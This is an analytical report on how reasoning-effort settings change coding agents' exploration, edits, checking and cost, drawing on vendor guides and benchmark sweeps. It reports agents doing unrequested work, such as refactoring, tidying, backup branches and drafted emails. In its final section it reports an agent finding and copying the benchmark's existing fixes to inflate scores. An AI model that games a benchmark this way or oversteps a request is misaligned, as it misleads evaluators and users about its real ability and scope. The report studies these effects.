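Presumably, both models sometimes go beyond the request at high effort and above. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens or what the extra work is. It might be refactored code, or it might be another round of tests or a longer explanation, neither of which changes the user's files.

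Narrower work at low effort can also leave things out. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 takes instructions literally, particularly at lower effort, and doesn't apply an instruction about one item to similar items or infer requests the user didn't make. For example, if a user asks for a rounding error to be fixed on the invoice page and the receipt page has the same error, an agent that follows the request literally fixes only the invoice. Some users would be glad of the small change, while others would consider the work incomplete. Lower effort could therefore reduce overreach but increase underreach. Anthropic also sees some risk that Opus 4.8 will think too little about moderately complex tasks at low effort.

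For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic supplies an instruction for preventing "unrequested tidying or refactoring at higher effort", which implies that the model does this at least some of the time. The instruction rules out cleaning up around a bug fix, adding features, and handling errors that can't occur. Anthropic also says that, without guidance, Fable 5 can elaborate more than a task needs, especially at higher effort, both in messages to the user and in code comments that describe what the next line does.

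Anthropic's guide doesn't explain why Fable 5 tidies. Both explanations from the previous section would fit: graders that reward extra work, and a habit that low effort suppresses.

Anthropic says Fable 5 occasionally takes other unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or creating backup branches of the code as a precaution, but doesn't link them to effort. Neither action would appear in a comparison of the project's files before and after the run, so an edit footprint can miss some kinds of overreach.

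For several other models, the companies describe unrequested work without mentioning effort at all:

| Model | Unrequested work that the company describes | Instruction that the company suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Extra files, unnecessary abstractions, flexibility that nobody requested | Make only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra steps, or the model's own view of what the task should be | Deliver what the user asked for, at the intended scope |
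| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixes to nearby code, extended behaviour, more test files than the change needs | Report other problems at the end instead of fixing them |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broader tests than a small task requires | Match the testing to the size of the change |

Opus 4.6 is the most informative case because Anthropic discusses both its exploration and its edits in the same guide. Anthropic says the model explores more at higher effort, and recommends lowering the effort if the model is still too aggressive. It also describes the model's habit of overengineering, but doesn't link that habit to higher effort or suggest lowering the effort to reduce it. This is weak evidence that effort has more influence on how much Opus 4.6 reads than on how much it changes.

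When asked for an open-ended feature, Fable 5.1 sometimes adds more than the request called for. Anthropic reports that the suggested instruction greatly reduces these extras and the amount of test code the model commits, while the model completes tasks about as often as before. If so, most of the extra work wasn't necessary to complete the tasks. A harness that already includes such an instruction could also hide differences between effort levels that would appear without it.

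OpenAI relies on instructions for its recent models too. For GPT-6.2, it tells developers to describe how narrow a change should be and when the model should add a test. The advice on effort is in a separate part of the guide, about completing tasks, and OpenAI doesn't connect the two. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends a short written policy on what each kind of request authorises. If the user asks for a diagnosis, the agent should inspect the code and report back without changing anything. If the user asks for a fix, the agent can make and test local changes within the scope of the request, but it needs confirmation before materially expanding that scope.

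An effort level couldn't replace such a policy. A user who wants a diagnosis may want the agent to read every related file and run every test, but edit nothing. That requires both high effort and a strict limit on changes, which a single setting can't express.

### Verbosity and the length of replies

OpenAI's verbosity parameter sets a general range for output length, and the model still follows developer and user instructions within that range. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI suggests high verbosity for thorough explanations of documents or extensive refactoring, and low verbosity for concise answers or focused code such as database queries. OpenAI warns that more concise answers can be better or worse, depending on the use.

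The default is medium in both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says low is often a better starting point for concise responses from GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes the parameter as a default level of detail for each request, with the prompt supplying anything specific to the task. OpenAI doesn't mention the parameter in its GPT-6.2 guide, where it describes Astra as more concise by default and advises developers to revisit older instructions such as "be concise".

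OpenAI says that verbosity leaves the model's reasoning approach mostly the same, so it presumably expects little change in which files an agent opens. Verbosity can still affect how much an agent changes, because at medium and high verbosity GPT-5.4 writes longer, more structured code with explanations inside it. For the three-line fix to the web shop's discount, an agent at high verbosity might read the same files and make the same correction but add five lines of comments, changing eight lines instead of three. OpenAI's statement is about generating code in general, so it is uncertain whether small edits to existing files grow to the same degree.

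OpenAI suggests high verbosity for extensive refactoring because that job needs a lot of output. It doesn't claim that an agent at high verbosity starts refactoring on its own.

OpenAI's GPT-5 guide included the early experience of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with the model. According to a summary by The Decoder, a news site, tuning verbosity and reasoning effort together with precise prompts helped Cursor balance status updates, code clarity and autonomy, while minimising unnecessary questions and tool calls. Cursor found GPT-5 too verbose, set verbosity to low everywhere, and then added an instruction to write code for clarity first, according to an anonymous blog, vibe-code.pages.dev. If this account is accurate, the verbosity setting alone didn't give Cursor both the short messages and the readable code it wanted.

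We can't tell from Cursor's experience whether verbosity affects tool calls, because the company changed the verbosity, the effort level and the prompts together. Isolating the effect would require running the same tasks at several verbosity levels, with everything else fixed, and comparing both the trajectories and the final code. Counting comments separately from working code would help, because extra comments would add to the changed lines and could look like overreach.

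Anthropic's guidance on whether effort also changes the length of the visible reply varies by model. In its general description, Anthropic says that effort affects all tokens in a response, including text and explanations. But it says that effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies, and that lower effort doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's, because the setting controls how much the model thinks "rather than how much it says". For both models, the company recommends asking for a shorter reply in the prompt.

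Fable 5.1 fits the general description even less well. According to that description, Claude might explain its plan before acting at higher effort. But Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long runs than Fable 5 did, especially at higher effort. Users may see nothing for minutes while the agent works.

Both kinds of statement can be true if effort mainly changes the total number of tokens. An agent at high effort might think for three times as long and make twice as many tool calls, then write a closing message of the usual length. The general description may also fit some models better than others. In either case, the length of a reply is a poor guide to how much the agent did. With Fable 5.2 or Opus 5, for example, a short summary could follow a run that read four files or one that read forty.

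### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Unlike outsiders, the companies know how they trained the effort levels and can examine reasoning that they hide from customers. OpenAI, for example, charges for reasoning tokens but doesn't return the raw reasoning text. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 keeps to the request at low effort may well be based on thousands of internal runs.

It has published few of those results, though, and the figures companies publish are mostly about scores and costs. The charts in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* show how performance changes with effort. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) presents Anthropic's benchmarks of cost and performance and argues that many applications can cut costs without losing performance, partly by matching effort to the task. Developers can learn from such figures whether a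 higher level is worth the money, but not whether the agent scored better by reading more files, running more tests or rewriting more code.

Hallie includes graphs of effort and token use, but labels the curves as illustrations, not benchmark data. In one example she gives, the same prompt produced roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort. This is only one prompt, and the total includes thinking, tool calls and text, so the increase could come from a much wider search or just from longer thinking about the same files.

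OpenAI is more specific about the effects of shortening system prompts. In a sample of its internal coding-agent runs, shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut total tokens by 41 to 66 percent, though OpenAI advises readers to treat these ranges as directional. The figures don't concern effort, but they show that OpenAI can measure how a configuration change affects its agents and could report similar figures for effort levels.

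Commercial interests could bias these claims in either direction. Companies charge the same rate per token for thinking, tool calls and text, so they earn more from each request at higher effort, but they also want their models to look efficient and careful. Even so, many of their statements are unflattering to their products. Anthropic says that most of Fable 5.2's gain in capability is already present at high effort, and that max often brings only a small further gain at greater cost. It also warns about Fable 5's tidying. Such admissions deserve more weight than general praise, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra "excels" at respecting task boundaries.

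It is harder to interpret a company's guide when it doesn't link effort to scope. These guides are meant to help developers fix common problems, and Anthropic says its guide to Opus 5 covers the behaviours that most often need tuning. If most customers run Opus 5 at its default level, Anthropic might hear many complaints about expanded tasks without learning whether the problem is worse at xhigh. The lack of a link in its guide is therefore weak evidence that no link exists. The same is true for GPT-6.2, where OpenAI discusses effort and scope separately.

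The claims also may not apply to other models. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, the version just before it. It tells developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it again before applying it to another. Its claims about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 are therefore a reason to look for the same pattern in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but not to assume it.

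Anthropic reports that an instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions in Fable 5.1, so it must have some way of counting them. Counting them at each effort level, on the same tasks and without that instruction, would provide far better evidence about how effort affects scope than any of the descriptions in its guides.

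## Counts of actions, reads and edits at different effort settings

The companies say that their agents explore more at higher effort, but rarely say how much more. In most effort sweeps by outside researchers, coding agents take clearly more actions at higher effort, often around 1.7 times as many at xhigh as at low. In the most detailed sweep, exploration grew faster than editing. There is much less evidence on how much code the agents end up changing.

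### Claude Opus 4.8 at four effort levels

The most detailed counts come from Badertdinov and Golubev, who ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at effort settings from low to xhigh. They used 110 Python tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that draws on recent activity in public code repositories. For each task, the agent gets a description of a problem and a copy of the repository.

Their parser sorts the agent's calls into ten categories, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. The table shows averages per run. The 95 percent intervals are for the changes from low to xhigh effort and were calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks.

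| | Low | Medium | xhigh | Change, low to xhigh (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 | +12.7 (11.0 to 14.5) |
| Events that change a file | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 | +3.0 (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Runs that inspect the changes after the last write | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% | +54.1 points (45.9 to 61.8) |
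| "Unproductive tail" actions | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | −0.5 (−5.6 to 2.5) |

At xhigh, the agent took about 1.7 times as many actions as at low. It made 1.9 times as many exploring and reading actions and 1.5 times as many file changes. Exploring and reading made up 55 percent of the added actions, and file changes about 13 percent. The intervals for all three increases are well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval for the change in test runs extends from a fall of more than a third to a rise of almost half.

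The largest relative change is in how often the agent reviewed its own work. At low effort, it ran a command such as git diff, which displays the changes made so far, after its last successful write to a non-test file in about one run in eight. At xhigh, it did so in about two runs in three. These commands add to the action count without changing any code.

Most of the increase came between high and xhigh effort. Moving from low to medium added an average of 4.2 actions, medium to high added 4.3, and high to xhigh added 14.6. A user might barely notice the change from low to high, but going from high, which averaged 39.8 actions, to xhigh makes a run more than a third longer. Badertdinov and Golubev didn't test max effort in the sweep.

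### Stable shares and a flat tail

The share of actions that read a file hardly changed with effort. It was 23.2 percent at low, 24.3 at medium, 23.9 at high and 25.2 at xhigh. But multiplying the shares by the totals gives roughly 7 file reads per run at low effort and 14 at xhigh. The share stayed about the same because the agent did more of most other things too. (These products are approximate, because the shares leave out calls that the harness rejected or the parser couldn't classify.)

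At xhigh, the agent makes more file changes (8.3, up from 5.4), but they make up a smaller share of its actions (15.4 percent, down from 19.9) because its other actions increased faster. Readers who see only the shares could wrongly conclude that the agent edits less at xhigh.

Some of the increase in read calls may come from the agent reading the same code in smaller pieces. The shell command that prints a chosen range of lines made up only about 2 to 4 percent of reads at every effort level, and its share fell slightly as effort rose, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Claude Code's own reading tool can also return part of a file, so the evidence doesn't rule it out.

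The "unproductive tail" is the number of actions an agent attempts after its last productive event, which is either a successful change to a non-test file or a passing test. If an agent fixes a bug, runs a test that passes, opens one more file and submits, its tail is one action. In the sweep, the tail stayed at around five actions, while its share of the run fell from about a fifth at low effort to a tenth at xhigh. The added actions therefore came mostly before the last productive event.

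This doesn't show that the added actions were useful. If the agent spends fifteen actions on a wrong theory and then fixes the bug, none of the fifteen count toward the tail. Rerunning tests that already pass also resets the tail to zero, because each pass counts as productive. The interval is wide too. Badertdinov and Golubev checked their parser only on single actions, not on measures like this one that depend on the order of many actions.

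### Why more edits may not mean a wider change

The rise from 5.4 to 8.3 file changes is this sweep's closest measure of the edit footprint, but it is uncertain because the parser is less reliable on edits than on reads. The language models that supplied the reference labels may also make some of the same mistakes. Errors equally common at every effort level would have little effect on the ratio, but if the agent edits differently at xhigh, the errors there could differ too.

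A bigger problem is that the parser counts events, but the user receives only their combined result. In the example of the web shop that applies a discount twice, an agent at low effort might correct the price calculation and add a test, which is two events. At xhigh, it might write a temporary script that reproduces the bug, correct the calculation, fix a mistake in that correction, add the same test, and delete the script. Those five events could produce the same final code as the two at low effort.

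Badertdinov and Golubev also don't report how many distinct files the agent opened, so the additional reads could be of new files or of files it had already seen. An agent that edits more often probably also rereads the same files more often to check them.

The sweep is therefore strong evidence that this agent does more at higher effort, and good evidence that much of the extra activity is exploration. It is weak evidence that the agent changes more of the user's code, and it can't show whether anyone wanted the added edits.

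### Other effort sweeps

Badertdinov and Golubev also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at two effort levels on the same tasks, in a generic harness where the agent works mainly through shell commands. It averaged 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at xhigh, or 1.8 times as many. Claude Opus 4.8 took 1.5 times as many actions at its own xhigh level as at its own medium level. For GPT-5.5, the share of actions that were file reads again barely changed (26.4 to 27.5 percent), while the share that were file changes fell from 15.8 to 11.2 percent. In counts, reads rose from roughly 6 to 12 and file changes from roughly 4 to 5. The number of edits is an especially poor measure of how much code GPT-5.5 changed, because it made about 70 percent of its edits with short Python scripts.

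The result was similar on harder tasks. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at low, high and xhigh effort on 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports. They chose tasks where the original developers' fix touched at least two files and 40 lines. Compared with low effort, xhigh added 23 to 30 turns per task and cost 2.4 to 4.5 times as much. Sonnet 5 averaged about 35 turns at low effort, so it took roughly 1.7 to 1.9 times as many turns at xhigh.

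The longer runs didn't reliably solve more tasks. Sonnet 5 solved 12 of the 25 at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at xhigh. Opus 5 solved 17, 18 and 16 at the same settings. All six runs that hit the time limit, and all four that ended without any code change, were at high or xhigh effort. Such runs make edit footprints harder to compare, because an agent that runs out of time may leave a very small change after a lot of work.

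In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a small sweep of Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two tasks that involve building software from a written specification: the core of a business accounting system (the ERP task) and the geometry engine of a drawing program (the CAD task). They first confirmed that the effort setting reached the model.

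| | Low | Medium | High | xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP task, turns | 9 | 18 | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| ERP task, cost | $1.00 | $1.85 | $2.71 | $4.37 | $4.79 |
| CAD task, turns | 65 | 64 | 46 | 101 | 121 |
| CAD task, cost | $6.95 | $8.09 | $7.09 | $13.36 | $15.93 |

The agent earned full marks on both tasks at every effort level, after the researchers repaired two faulty checks that the CAD program had failed at all five levels. On the ERP task, the number of turns rose with each increase in effort and more than tripled overall. On the CAD task, the number of turns fell to its lowest at high effort, then more than doubled. With so few runs, the dip could be due to chance. The identical scores are also weak evidence about whether more effort improves the result, because no run could have scored higher.

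These two tasks are weaker evidence about exploration than the bug fixes, because an agent that builds a program from a specification has no large codebase to search and nearly everything it writes is new. The extra turns could include more writing, testing or repair of its own code, and a count of turns doesn't distinguish between them.

Higher effort doesn't always lead to more actions. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 at none, low, high and max effort on several benchmarks in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* On SWE-bench Verified, the average number of turns rose with effort. On τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer service requests for an airline and a shop, the number of turns stayed almost the same while the output grew, because the agent thought for longer between roughly the same actions.

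The type of task probably explains the difference. To change a flight, an agent has to look up the booking, check the rules and make the change, and longer thought doesn't create many more places to look. A code repository offers thousands of files to open and tests to run. (Switching reasoning off entirely is a separate case, because it can make runs longer.)

Open-ended tasks leave even more room for extra actions. *SWE-sweep* (2026) has agents find and fix bugs on their own in 100 repositories, each containing between 4 and 239 known bugs. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort one step, from high to xhigh, increased its average from 75 to 204 turns per repository. Its output tripled, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 1.4 to 2.5 percent, which still left many bugs for it to work on.

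A sweep can also fail because the setting never reaches the model. When Weinberger and Hozez tested the effort control on seven open-weight models from one hosting provider, higher levels didn't reliably produce more output and sometimes produced less, so they left those models out of the effort comparison. Otherwise, they might have concluded that effort doesn't affect tool calls, when the provider just wasn't applying the setting properly.

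### Effort compared with the harness and the model

A developer who wants an agent to explore more or less can also change the harness or the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single shell tool. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares seven models on engineering tasks in codebases unfamiliar to the models. The table lists some counts from both papers next to those from the effort sweeps. A "step" is one call to the model, also called a turn.

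| What changed | Setting | Count | Lowest and highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, low to xhigh | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Actions | 31.3 and 54.4 | 1.7 |
| Effort, medium to xhigh | GPT-5.5 in a generic harness | Actions | 24.2 and 43.4 | 1.8 |
| Effort, high to xhigh | GPT-5.6 Luna in *SWE-sweep* | Turns | 75 and 204 | 2.7 |
| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort | Actions | 33.2 and 39.8 | 1.2 |
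| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tested by Liu and Han | Steps | 88 and 141 | 1.6 |
| Model | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort | Actions | 12.8 and 24.4 | 1.9 |
| Model | Four models at xhigh in *SWE-sweep* | Turns | 76 and 323 | 4.3 |
| Model | Seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Median steps | 33 and 166 | 5.0 |

Going by these figures, raising the effort changes the number of actions about as much as changing the harness does, or somewhat more. The number differs most between models. The rows cover different tasks, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

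Claude Opus 4.8 offers the cleanest comparison between the effects of effort and harness, because both sets of runs used the same tasks. At high effort, it averaged 39.8 actions in Claude Code and 33.2 in the generic harness. At medium effort in Claude Code, it averaged 35.5. Switching from Claude Code to the generic harness at high effort therefore reduced the number of actions more than lowering effort from high to medium within Claude Code.

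A larger gap between harnesses appears on easy tasks. Weinberger and Hozez compared Claude Code with a lighter harness called PI.DEV, mostly using open-weight models that solved nearly every task in both. The models took 5 to 7 turns in PI.DEV and 10 to 41 in Claude Code. Kimi-K2.7-Code stayed at around 10 turns in Claude Code, while several others came close to the limit on tasks that took them seven turns or fewer in PI.DEV.

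The harness can also change how much the effort setting matters. Weinberger and Hozez wrote software that chose an effort level to suit each task, and tried it with Claude Sonnet 5 in two harnesses. It cut costs by about 19 percent in Claude Code and 75 percent in DeepSeek Harness, which turned on heavy reasoning for every request by default. The saving depended largely on the effort level each harness started with. These cost figures don't show how many tool calls the agent avoided.

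Replacing a model with its successor can change the number of actions more than changing the effort level does. At medium effort in the generic harness, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, a drop of almost half. Fewer actions don't necessarily mean that the newer model saw less code, as the ytmusicapi example showed.

The number of steps in a run is also a poor indicator of its quality. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, yet GPT-6 Astra reached 95 percent of Opus 5.5's score. Within each model, the number of steps had almost no relation to the score.

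The task can matter more than all of these choices. Weinberger and Hozez found that Sonnet 5 at low effort made about 5 tool calls per task on a set of easier tasks and 34 on the 25 hard ones, in the same harness. A team that compared last month's runs at low effort with this month's at xhigh could mistake a difference in the tasks for an effect of the setting.

A few extreme runs can also distort an average. When Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in the OpenHands harness on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, about 10 percent of the runs accounted for 73 percent of all turns. If higher effort made such runs slightly more common, the average could rise sharply while the typical run stayed the same. Reporting medians alongside averages would let readers see whether this had happened.

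### Which files the agent reads and changes

Liu and Han counted steps and also checked which source files the agents changed. For each pair of runs on the same task, they divided the number of files that both runs edited by the number that at least one run edited. A score of 1 means the two runs edited exactly the same files.

For five models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, pairs of runs by the same model scored 0.80 on average in the same harness and 0.79 in different harnesses, which was not detectably different. Pairs of runs by different models in the same harness scored 0.74, a small but detectable drop.

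Yet the harness did affect how many actions the agents took. One of the five models, GLM-5.3-Flash, made about 98 tool calls per task in Claude Code and 59 in OpenCode, with its effort set to high in both. An agent can evidently make many more calls and still change much the same files. Higher effort could therefore plausibly add actions without widening the change, but Liu and Han didn't vary the effort, so their results can't confirm it.

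Exploration, step count and the final change also varied separately in *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), which gave three models six sets of tools for fixing bugs while keeping what the tools could do as similar as possible. When the agents could search the code with ordinary-language questions, they reached over 11 percent more of the relevant files than with a shell alone, but their final changes were still much alike from one attempt to the next. When they worked by writing Python instead, they took 41.6 percent fewer steps and solved about as many tasks.

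*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which covers agents that try to improve how an AI model is trained, did find that the kinds of changes agents made differed with effort. At low effort, they mostly adjusted training budgets, logging and optimisation settings. At high effort, they altered the training objective, replaced learning rules or added new supervision. The high-effort edits were more ambitious and affected different parts of the program, but they weren't necessarily larger, since a new objective might take three lines and a new logging system fifty. The assignment also encouraged ambitious changes, so the result may not apply when a user asks for one small fix.

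*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the agent's final change with a reference fix by counting the files changed, the lines added and deleted, and the functions or similar units changed. To measure exploration, it divides the number of distinct files the agent read or edited by the number it ended up changing.

If the reference fix for the web shop changes three lines in one file, Run C changed four times as many files and twenty times as many lines. Run B read eleven files and changed one, so its exploration ratio is 11. Run A's ratio is 4. If the four files Run C changed were among the five it read, its ratio is 1.25. Run C read more files than Run A but has a lower ratio because it changed more files. If higher effort increased both the number of files read and the number changed, the ratio could stay flat or fall, so a sweep should also report the number of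 files read.

Liu and Han's overlap score could also be used in an effort sweep. Researchers could measure the overlap between the files changed at low and xhigh effort, with the overlap between two runs at the same level as the baseline. If the two scores matched, effort would have little influence on which files the agent changes, even if it took twice as many actions at one level as at the other. Researchers would still need to compare the number of changed lines separately, because two runs can edit the same file but add very different amounts of code.

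## What the extra actions at higher effort are for

At higher effort, coding agents use many of their extra actions to check their own work. In some tests, they also look more often for a fix that someone else has already written. The extra actions can help on hard tasks, but they mostly add time and cost on tasks the agent can already solve at low effort.

The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested eight models on four benchmarks. AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond contain mathematics and science questions that a model answers in a single response. The other two benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro has software tasks set in real code repositories. The researchers used 44 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. To limit costs, they ran each agent task only once at each effort level.

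### Longer runs for the same result

Sun and colleagues compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every effort level. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average costs on these tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The output charges, which include reasoning, are the total minus the input charges.

| | Low | xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 14.7 | 28.4 |
| Input charges | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| Output charges | $0.10 | $0.64 |
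| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 |

The number of calls almost doubled, but the cost rose about 4.5 times, partly because each call resends the agent's whole history to the model. If every step adds a similar amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total text the model processes. The model also wrote more in each call.

Restricting the comparison to always-solved tasks helps to separate necessary steps from unnecessary ones. Suppose an agent at low effort gives up on a difficult bug after ten calls, but at xhigh fixes it after sixty. The fifty extra calls produced a working fix, so it would be wrong to call them unnecessary. Comparing all the successful runs at each level would also mislead, because the successes at xhigh may include harder tasks. On always-solved tasks, the tasks and outcomes are the same at every level, so any extra calls at higher effort don't increase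 the number of tasks solved.

However, the restriction leaves out the hard tasks where extra steps are most likely to matter. It also leaves no room for the results to improve, as in Liu and colleagues' sweep, where the agent earned full marks at every level. And a single success at low effort may have been lucky. If an agent solves a task 60 percent of the time at low effort and 95 percent at xhigh, the extra steps make it more reliable, but comparing one successful run at each level would make them look useless.

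Sun and colleagues also found a similar pattern in cost when they analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. On tasks that were always solved, the average cost rose with every increase in effort for all five models. From low to xhigh, it rose by a factor of 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Input made up 69 to 91 percent of the cost, which suggests that long histories added more to it than long reasoning did.

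The increase also varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the same change in effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Sonnet 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a multiplier on the amount of work than a budget the agent uses only on hard tasks.

### Tasks solved at low effort and failed at high effort

Higher effort usually increases the number of tasks an agent solves, but the agent can fail a task that it solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues found that this happened to all eight models when they compared each model's lowest and highest effort levels. These losses don't show up in the totals. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

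Chance alone can produce many of these losses. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving a task at either effort level, it has a 16 percent chance of succeeding at low effort and failing at high. Across 25 such tasks, we'd expect about four losses and four gains even if effort made no difference.

Other repeated runs show how common this is. Weinberger and Hozez reran ten tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 had solved at only one of two effort levels, and this time it solved six of them at both. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on 500 tasks with two prompts. It solved 359 tasks with each prompt, including 27 that it failed with the other.

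The DeepSWE data provide a stricter test, because a task counts as lost only if all four runs at the higher level fail. Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when its effort rose from high to xhigh, so its total fell from 90 to 85. Sun and colleagues found that such losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort makes an agent worse at particular tasks. But their results show that users who choose a higher level can't count on keeping every success from a lower one.

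### More checking, whether the agent passes or fails

Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label steps in the agents' trajectories on 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro. They counted three kinds of label as checking: planning a check, running one, and confirming that a result matched what the agent expected.

On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's own runs contained more checking at its highest labelled effort level than at its lowest:

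| Outcome at both levels | Checking labels per run, lowest level | Highest level | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 6.6 | 12.3 | 86% |
| Failed | 4.3 | 5.5 | 28% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models did more checking at higher effort, both on tasks they passed at both effort levels and on tasks they failed at both. Evaluation, the broad group of actions that includes checking, also changed the most as a share of the labelled text, so longer runs alone don't explain the increase.

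These comparisons show that an agent can check more without changing the outcome. But they leave out the tasks where the outcome changed, so they can't show that extra checks never matter. If an agent fails a task at low effort and passes it at high effort because it found a mistake, that task is in neither group.

The labels are also uncertain. They come from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used descriptions of agents in research papers to develop ten broad actions, divided into 120 detailed categories. On a sample of 36 quotes, three models matched a human's choice of broad action 72 to 83 percent of the time, but matched the detailed category only 31 to 36 percent of the time. On a separate sample of 90 quotes, people agreed with each other on the detailed category only 30 percent of the time.

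Sun and colleagues count checking by adding together three of these detailed categories. This removes some of the error, because the total doesn't change if the labelling model confuses planning a check with running one. The direction is also consistent across eight models, which makes it less likely that labelling errors produced the result. The exact figures are less reliable, and a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 labels doesn't mean that the agent ran six more tests, because some of the labels are for plans and conclusions.

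### What Kimi K3 does with more reasoning

Zeng and colleagues used a different labelling scheme in their November 2026 study of wasted tokens. They varied the effort of just one model, Kimi K3, because it was the only one they tested that makes its full reasoning available. They labelled its reasoning separately from its visible responses and tool calls, using eight categories:

| Category | What the agent is doing |
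|---|---|
| Frame | Working out what the task is and what limits apply |
| Plan | Deciding on an overall approach |
| Retrieve | Looking up information without changing anything |
| Interpret | Making sense of what a tool returned |
| Derive | Reaching a conclusion from information it already has |
| Mutate | Producing the result, such as an edit or a final reply |
| Verify | Checking a result before any problem has appeared |
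| Recover | Responding to a problem, such as a failed test |

As effort rose, reasoning on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified shifted most towards Verify. On customer service tasks it shifted most towards Retrieve, and on two benchmarks of general tool use towards Interpret. Derive's share fell or stayed about the same on all of these tasks. The extra reasoning therefore went more to getting information, understanding it and checking results than to working things out from information the model already had.

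The mix of visible actions changed much less than the mix of reasoning. Badertdinov and Golubev found a similar pattern in Opus 4.8. It took many more actions at xhigh than at low effort, but exploring and reading still made up about half of the total.

Both studies found that checking becomes more prominent in software tasks at higher effort, although they used different labels and largely different models. Zeng and colleagues' results also suggest that this pattern doesn't hold for every kind of work. For example, an agent that handles airline bookings may use extra effort mainly to look up more information.

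### Looking for an existing fix

SWE-Bench Pro uses software problems that developers have already solved, and in the original version of the benchmark, agents could sometimes find the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. Reading the fix is also a form of exploration, though the benchmark's designers hadn't meant to leave it accessible.

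In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a task in 15 calls with reasoning off. At xhigh, it did the same work, then found the existing fix, replaced its own version with it and confirmed that the two files matched. That run took 27 calls and cost more than five times as much. Some of the extra calls on tasks that were always solved may have gone into finding and comparing existing fixes.

Sun and colleagues also made a corrected version of the benchmark that blocks access to these fixes. The table shows how many of the 44 tasks four of the models solved at low effort and at the highest level tested, which was xhigh for the first two models and max for the other two.

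| Model | Original, low | Original, highest | Corrected, low | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 34 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 35 | 25 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 41 | 24 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 | 37 | 24 | 32 |

In the original version, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to solve seven more tasks at higher effort, but in the corrected version it gains none. Sonnet 5's gain of eleven becomes a loss of three. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gain seven and eight tasks, so access to existing fixes doesn't explain all of the benefit of higher effort. At their highest effort levels, all eight models solved fewer tasks in the corrected version, and the drop was statistically significant for five.

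A score at high effort can therefore overstate how much better the agent is at solving problems. The corrected scores are also imperfect. They come from single runs, and Sun and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure, which is more likely to affect runs at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol also kept looking for answers online on 68.2 percent of the corrected tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1 percent at low. The restrictions blocked every attempt, so these searches used up steps without helping the agent.

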